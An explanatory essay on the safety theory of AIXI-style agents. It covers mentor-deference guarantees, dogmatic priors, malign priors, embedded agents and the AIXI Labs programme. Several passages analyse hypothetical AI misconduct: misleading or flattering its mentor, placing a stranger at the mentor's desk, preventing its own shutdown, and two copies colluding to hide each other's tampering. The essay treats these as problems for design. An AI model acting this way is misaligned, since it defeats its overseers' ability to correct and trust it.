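The theorems about Mentee, BoMAI, the pessimistic agent and the cautious imitator all represent the mentor as a policy $\pi_h(a\mid h_{<t})$, a fixed rule that gives the probability of each action after each history. The rule can be very complicated, and the history includes everything the agent has said and done, so a mentor who gets tired, changes their mind or believes a lie still follows some policy. The theorems therefore don't distinguish between a mentor with good judgement and the same mentor after the agent has misled them. They also assume that the prior is well-behaved and that the agent is outside the world it acts in, and researchers have challenged all of these assumptions.

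### Mentors who make mistakes or believe a lie

The agent's performance is compared with the mentor's only from the current history onwards, so an agent that has confused its mentor only has to do as well as a confused mentor. The safety theorems rule out an event altogether only if no mentor would cause it, whatever history the agent could bring about.

Suppose a mentor makes a fatal mistake in one handover in a million when well informed, and in one in a hundred when misled. If the agent's earlier actions have misled the mentor in 1 per cent of handovers, the average risk per handover rises to about one in 10,000. Over 1,000 handovers, the chance of a fatal mistake increases from 0.1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent.

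These agents gain little by misleading a mentor whose only role is to take control when they defer. The agent that Ebtekar and Cohen describe plans as if it would never hand over control, so a mentor's later decisions don't affect its plans. But if the same person's approval also supplies the reward, the agent has the usual motive to flatter or deceive them, and a deceived person then takes control. Designers could give the two roles to different people.

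Adding a mentor can improve the agent's performance, but it may weaken the safety guarantee and cannot strengthen it. Ebtekar and Cohen allow several mentors, who may be people or trusted AI systems. Their capability theorem compares the agent with the best mentor who gets a reasonable share of the turns, but the safety guarantee covers only what *all* the mentors avoid. If each mentor has a 1 per cent chance of being someone who would disable an alarm to save time, a team of ten has nearly a 10 per cent chance of including such a person. Any mentor can take the safety handovers, so designers could reserve those for the most careful one, but the others would still set precedents during their exploratory turns.

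### Which person the machine should obey

Cole Wyeth, the founder of AIXI Labs, thinks the first difficulty is telling the machine who its principal is. In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, he points out that nobody can write down a formula for a particular human being. If the principal is instead defined as whoever has access to a certain terminal, a machine that seizes the terminal becomes its own principal. Wyeth makes a related objection to assistance games in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*. If the principal is a terminal, it is unclear what the terminal's utility function is supposed to be.

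A brain scanner would make the definition unnecessary. Somebody could scan the right person, and a faithful simulation from the scan would share that person's preferences. Wyeth uses this thought experiment to argue that the goal makes sense, but he expects scanning to lag decades behind AI. The machine therefore has to learn whom to serve and what they want.

Machines can learn to recognise cats from photographs, although nobody can define a cat mathematically. Nobody can mathematically define what people want either, but no snapshot shows all of it, so a machine has to learn it by acting and observing the results. This takes competence, and a competent learner can interfere with its own correction. Wyeth argues that because competence has to come first, the machine may be able to resist correction before it has learned to care about what people want. This is a reply to the objection that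 a machine smart enough to fight its correction would also be smart enough to know what people want.

Engineers usually deal with faulty learning by deploying a system, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wyeth thinks this stops working once the machine has more influence than its makers over how to recover from a failure. Evolution gave people pain and disgust, which keep them out of many traps. Developers will select machines for a similar talent for survival, but losing the off-switch is a trap only from the human point of view. The argument is informal. Wyeth wanted to reduce it to an equation for the trade-off between competence and safety, but leaves that to future work.

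Agents that defer to a mentor avoid part of this difficulty. The handover rule is in the program from the first step, so the agent doesn't have to learn to care about anyone before it defers. The rule also identifies the mentor by a piece of hardware rather than by a formula, but the designers have to control who uses that hardware. If the agent pays a stranger to sit at the mentor's desk, the next handover goes to the stranger. The safety theorems cover this case only if some program could recognise the intruder from the agent's own record, for instance because the record includes data from a fingerprint reader. Wyeth doesn't consider conservative agents of this kind hopeless, but he thinks more should be possible, since people somehow grow up to be nice without remaining deferential all their lives.

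### Answers that no longer count

Some of Kosoy's agents expect some of their human's answers to be worthless. In these models, a state is corrupted if what the person says there no longer reflects what they think, perhaps because the agent has manipulated them. If we count corruption as a trap, the delegation rule from Kosoy's 2019 paper should keep the agent out of it, because under that rule the agent takes only actions that its advisor might take. This requires that the advisor never take an action that leads to corruption, even by accident.

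In a related proposal, dialogic reinforcement learning, the agent asks its user questions in a formal language and attaches explanations. A variant meant to make this agent easier to correct has a prior that gives a small probability to "universe W", in which all the designers' assumptions are wrong and shutting down is far better than anything else. The agent shuts down immediately if it gives more than a threshold probability to the user answering yes to "W?" at any uncorrupted point in the future. The agent acts on its prediction of the answer, so nobody has to press a button. Corrupted futures also count in favour of shutdown, because otherwise the agent could avoid shutting down by concluding that most futures are corrupted.

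The variant is a sketch without a theorem, and its threshold could make the agent shut down too readily. If the user has a 1-in-10,000 chance per day of losing confidence in the design, the chance that this happens within ten years is 31 per cent. If a threshold of 5 per cent applies to the whole future, the agent would shut down at once unless it expected to retire within about 17 months. The method also acts too late if the user says yes only after the agent has released harmful subagents. An order to undo everything before shutting down would be better but is hard to specify.

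### An agent that obeys out of fear

Universe W shows how a designer might put deference into the prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) had already shown how strongly the prior can control AIXI's behavior, though it was meant as a warning. For any computable policy $\pi$, the paper constructs a "dogmatic" prior under which AIXI follows $\pi$ because deviating from it has lower expected reward.

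The construction needs one special environment, $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ produces the same percepts as the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. After the first deviation, $\nu$ gives zero reward for ever, which Leike and Hutter call hell. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi ,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. It still gives every computable environment a positive weight, so it is a legitimate universal prior.

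1. While the agent obeys, $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same percepts. No evidence can change their relative weights, and $\nu$ keeps a share of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$.
2. A deviation is worth nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$.
3. Following $\pi$ is worth $V_\xi^\pi$, the same as under the ordinary prior. The agent therefore obeys whenever $V_\xi^\pi$ is above $\varepsilon$.

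With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the agent is 99 per cent sure that disobedience leads to hell, and it will disobey only if it expects a value of 0.01 or less from obeying.

This prior hardly affects prediction. Each environment's weight falls by a factor of at most 200, which adds less than 8 bits to the bound on total surprise over the agent's whole life. For sequence prediction, a different choice of universal machine changes the number of errors only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such result holds for AIXI's behaviour. They also consider an agent with a finite lifetime and construct a prior that scrambles its actions with random bits before any program reads them. All policies then look equally good, and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. The claim that AIXI would seize its reward channel therefore depends on the prior, since some versions of AIXI would do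 nothing in order to avoid hell.

### Using the dogma on purpose

A designer who wanted a deferential agent could let $\pi$ be "carry out the latest order from the terminal, and wait if there is none". The resulting AIXI would obey, but its value would be within a small margin of $\pi$'s in every environment. Its knowledge of the world would go unused, because a person would have to think of every plan. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score close to the minimum on a standard measure of intelligence if the measure uses a different universal prior.

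A looser dogma looks more attractive. Suppose $\nu$ sends the agent to hell only for breaking a rule that a program can check, such as "after the stop signal, do nothing". Leike and Hutter don't discuss this case, but the same three steps seem to apply. If some plan that keeps the rule is worth more than $\varepsilon$, breaking the rule is never worthwhile. The agent then picks the best plan that keeps the rule, so it loses only the reward that it can't get without breaking the rule.

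This resembles a proof of obedience and capability together, but it has serious gaps.

- Fear doesn't work on an agent with nothing to lose. If a stopped agent gets no reward, obeying the stop signal is worth 0, and the agent may as well take its chances. The designers have to keep paying it after they stop it, and it has to believe that they will.
- The agent still prefers not to receive the signal. If work is worth 0.8 and a paid retirement 0.5, it gains 0.3 by talking the supervisor out of a shutdown. A rule against this would need a program that recognises manipulation.
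- One unpunished violation ends the fear. Suppose the agent's prospects sink below $\varepsilon$ during a bad period, it breaks the rule, and then it receives some reward. Under $\nu$ this was impossible, so $\nu$ loses all its weight for good.

Ebtekar and Cohen's agent fears rewards of $-L$ in a similar way, but nobody has to write a rule, because its fear applies to anything sufficiently new. They measure newness by the stopping probability $M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t})$. This is the chance that a randomly chosen program, reading the history from the beginning, halts exactly at the present moment. It is high when a short criterion, such as "the first time the alarm goes off", picks out that moment. For each such criterion, the prior contains a world in which reward is $-L$ from then on, which gives

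$$V_\xi^*(h_{<t})\le 1-c\,(L+1)\,M_{\text{stop}}(h_{<t}),$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. A mentor takes over when the value is −1 or lower, so a stopping probability of at least $2/(c(L+1))$ is enough to cause a handover. The stopping probabilities at all moments of one history add up to less than 1. If $L$ is a million and $c$ is 1/1,000, fewer than 500 moments can ever be this new.

Mentors can make a situation familiar to this agent by entering it first, but the dogmatic agent can't learn that a forbidden action is harmless without taking it.

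Neither design specifies which prior is right. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests favouring hypotheses that are easy to reach from what the reasoner already has, its "information vantage point". The paper represents this vantage point as a universal computer with an oracle in the computational sense. It proves that a rival predictor can outperform the resulting one only to the extent that the rival already contains information about the data. For prediction, this is a good answer to the charge that universal priors are arbitrary. It doesn't rule out dogmatic priors, because an obedient agent with a dogmatic prior predicts almost as well as one without.

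### Hypotheses with aims of their own

A prior might be dogmatic even if its designer tried to avoid this. Some researchers worry that a universal prior gives too much weight to malign hypotheses, which predict well for a long time and then mislead the reasoner. A very short program can describe a universe with simple laws, and if that universe runs long enough, intelligent beings might evolve in it. They might realise that reasoners elsewhere use universal priors, and put accurate predictions where a short program would read them off. At an important moment, they would change the predictions to serve their own aims.

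The true environment also needs a program, which must specify our physics and locate the agent's camera within it. Suppose this takes 1,000 bits, and the beings' version takes only 900 because they have arranged for their output to be easy to find. Their hypothesis then starts with $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times the weight of the true one. Both predict the same percepts until the beings choose to deviate, so no evidence can distinguish them before then. The first false prediction refutes the beings' hypothesis, but the agent may already have acted on it. The bound of 1,000 bits on total surprise allows about 100 occasions on which the agent gives the truth a probability of only one in 1,000.

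AIXI has to learn where its reward comes from, and Wyeth describes how a malign hypothesis with too much weight could give it a persistent and bizarrely wrong belief about this. Exploration would normally correct such a belief, but the hypothesis can also predict that exploring ends badly, which deters the agent from exploring, as in the dogmatic prior. To an observer, the agent might seem to have learned the wrong goal, although it would still be maximising expected reward.

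There are good reasons for doubt. Nobody has produced such a program, and it is far from clear that the beings' route would be shorter. They would have to guess which reasoners exist and what those reasoners will decide, and rival groups would compete for the same outputs. Simulating a whole universe also takes so much computing time that a limit on it would exclude most of these programs. Several AIXI researchers think the problem is unlikely to matter in practice.

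The safety designs differ in how well they would cope with malign models. In Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, a malign model can make the agent reject good plans, but it can't make a disastrous plan look good as long as the true model is also in the set. If malign models outweigh the true model by a factor of $10^{30}$, the set includes the true model only if $\beta$ begins with about 30 nines. Ebtekar and Cohen's safety theorem is less vulnerable because, in its proof, every program that fits the history has a double that behaves identically until the new event and then gives $-L$. Malign programs have such doubles too, so they can't outweigh the risk of $-L$.

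The proof doesn't involve the true environment, so this agent would refrain from causing simple new events by itself even if realizability failed. Realizability still matters for the agent's usefulness, because the bound on safety handovers contains the weight of the true environment. Without realizability, the agent might call its mentors indefinitely.

### A machine that is missing from its own world

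AIXI's hypotheses are programs that take the agent's actions as input. None of them contains the process that chose those actions, because that process is incomputable. AIXI can learn that a metal box goes flat when an anvil lands on it, but it has no hypothesis in which the box is doing its thinking. Critics call this the anvil problem. Wyeth doubts that it would arise in an approximation of AIXI. His series *AIXI Agent foundations* starts from the view that many of AIXI's supposed limitations can be repaired within the theory or never occur in practice.

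Shutdown is harder to represent than an anvil, because no percepts follow it. The closest equivalent in the theory is a program that prints percepts for a while and then stops. Because of such programs, the probabilities that AIXI's mixture gives to all possible next percepts add up to slightly less than 1. Leike and Hutter mention that the missing probability can be read as the agent's chance of death. The usual convention gives missing percepts a reward of 0, which is the worst possible outcome if rewards range from 0 to 1 but the best if they range from −1 to 0. How AIXI values the end of its percepts therefore depends on a convention, and experience can't correct that value, because an agent never records that it has stopped.

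Wyeth and Hutter (2025) argue in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as total ignorance about what comes next. A cautious agent might then assume the worst. Ebtekar and Cohen note that designers could get the same kind of pessimism by giving missing percepts a reward of $-L$, without adding negative rewards elsewhere.

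If an agent interprets shutdown as the end of its percepts, this choice could leave it in control with an incentive to prevent shutdown when it considers shutdown unlikely. Suppose work is worth 0.7, $L$ is 100, and the agent sees a 10 per cent chance of shutdown. Its expected value is 0.63 − 10, or about −9.4, so a mentor takes over and can carry out the shutdown. But at a 1 per cent chance, the value is 0.693 − 1, or about −0.3. This is above −1, so the agent keeps control, and it could gain about 1.0 by making shutdown impossible. The novelty theorem stops it from doing so only if the method is new.

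### What embedded agents repair

Researchers have tried to model the agent as part of its world. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future actions, whereas AIXI searches through all possible ones. Meulemans and colleagues go further with embedded agents whose hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent, and which predict their own actions together with their percepts.

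Such an agent reasons about a whole class of hypotheses, and that class must include a universe containing the agent. This looks circular. Suppose a machine asks an oracle whether the machine will output 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite. Any definite answer is wrong. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random in borderline cases. If it answers yes half the time, the machine outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the borderline case where random answers are allowed. Meulemans and colleagues use such an oracle to construct embedded agents that satisfy realizability and can predict one another consistently.

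Reflective oracles fill a gap in the AIXI model, and they also let agents represent copies of themselves and successors as powerful as they are. But the main results concern prediction and cooperation between agents, and don't guarantee that an agent will accept a shutdown. No ordinary computer program can answer all the questions that a reflective oracle answers.

The repair may remove a safety feature. The pessimistic agents have no direct motive to avoid handovers because they plan as if handovers never happen. An agent that predicts its own actions would learn that a mentor sometimes replaces it. If the agent earns 0.8 per step and the mentor earns 0.6, a 100-step handover loses 20 units of reward, and the agent would give up almost 20 units to prevent it. Designers would have to hide handovers from the planner or find another way to make the agent indifferent to them.

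Copies raise a further problem because an embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. Meulemans and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma between two copies of one embedded agent. Each copy cooperates because it expects the other to make the same choice, although conventional game theory recommends that both defect.

Now suppose one copy is the agent and the other is its trusted AI mentor. Each can report the other for tampering. If both keep quiet, each gets 3. If only one reports, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both report, each gets 1. Two conventional agents would report each other, but two embedded agents would keep quiet, even without communicating. The numbers are invented, but the paper's own examples of similar agents include systems built from the same base model. A human mentor is much less likely to keep quiet for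 this reason.

### What a neural network would have to imitate

Nobody can run any of these agents. Genewein and colleagues describe the existing approximations of AIXI as impractical, though they see signs that performance improves with more computing power and data. Cohen and Hutter's version with limits on time and memory is computable but extremely slow. Ebtekar and Cohen place their hope in neural networks, because recent research suggests that networks succeed by approximating universal induction. If so, developers might be able to adapt existing training methods to build a handcuffed agent. Ebtekar and Cohen also cite the pessimistic reward model of 2025 as evidence that training can make a network pessimistic.

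However, the safety theorem depends on very small probabilities, which ordinary training hardly controls. With $L$ equal to one million, the agent calls the mentor if its network assigns a probability of about 2 in a million to reward being $-L$ from now on. If the network puts this probability at 1 in 10 million, the agent never calls. Yet on ordinary data, where no such disaster occurs, the network with the lower estimate scores slightly better, by about 0.000002 nats per prediction. A network can therefore be an excellent approximation on average and still lack the property that the proof uses. Suwandi's counterexample about deferral points to the same weakness.

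An ensemble of networks, already proposed as a stand-in for the cautious imitator, could also replace a set of plausible world-models. The agent would then use the most pessimistic prediction. Shared mistakes would again be a serious problem. Suppose each of five networks misses a certain danger 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases. But if half of each network's misses come from a blind spot that all five share, they all miss it at least 5 per cent of the time, which is 5,000 times as often.

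Wyeth suggests detecting inputs that lie outside the training data, perhaps with a mixture of experts, a network made of several specialised parts. Such a detector would replace the stopping probability, which no program can compute. But learned detectors are fragile. In Wyeth's example, a cat detector trained on indoor iPhone pictures probably fails on a drone.

Searching for the best option makes such errors worse, as it does with predicted marks. If the detector misses one dangerous plan in 100, and the planner considers 1,000 dangerous plans with a higher predicted reward than any safe one, about ten will go undetected, and the planner will pick the one with the highest predicted reward.

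Many current systems also lack the parts the theorems refer to. A pretrained language model gives explicit probabilities for what comes next, much as AIXI's mixture does. But as Wyeth notes, further training with rewards produces a policy that doesn't show its plans, so there may be no predicted value to compare with −1. Developers would have to train a separate value estimate and make sure the policy follows it.

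Wyeth expects statements about AIXI to hold for real systems only in the limit, if at all. He therefore hopes to transfer only guarantees that still hold if the constants change, and he thinks these are more likely to concern control than exact agreement with human values. Ebtekar and Cohen's bound is sensitive to such a change because the required $L$ is $2^{K(E)+C}$, where $K(E)$ is the length of the program that recognises the event and $C$ is an unknown constant. If $C$ is 10 bits larger than the designers thought, they need an $L$ about 1,000 times as large.

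### The AIXI Labs programme

AIXI Labs, which launched in July 2026, aims to make this transfer by identifying risks and safety measures in variants of AIXI and then testing them on agents built from language models. The experiments will look for behaviour that the theory predicts, such as deception or power-seeking, and check whether mitigations derived from the theory prevent it. The mitigations draw heavily on Michael Cohen's conservative agents. The team considers success plausible only if alignment is fairly easy and there is somewhat more time than many people fear.

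The programme depends on the conjecture that continually trained agents come to resemble AIXI. AIXI Labs says that this needs a more rigorous argument. Its open questions include how to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve, and how limits on computation affect the preference for simple hypotheses. If the conjecture is false, a conservative variant of AIXI may still be a useful design, but we could infer little from its theorems about the systems that companies build.

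One reader of the announcement worried that a working variant of AIXI would be dangerous. The team replied that it studies the variants to apply their safety arguments to language models, and that if anything it would argue against training those models to be more like AIXI. It also conceded that insights about AIXI might advance capabilities.

According to a job notice, AIXI Labs has a core team of three (Wyeth, Hutter and Ebtekar), and the new researcher would help build its experimental work essentially from scratch.

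The first results since the launch are about capability and computation. In August, Yegon Kim, a research fellow there, and Juho Lee published *A Model-Free Universal AI*, which introduces AIQI and proves that Self-AIXI eventually comes within a small margin of the optimum, without the special assumptions that earlier proofs needed. Wyeth's posts between the launch and mid-September include an algorithm for mixing computable probability measures. Judging by their titles, none contains a new theorem about corrigibility or a test of a conservative agent on a language model.
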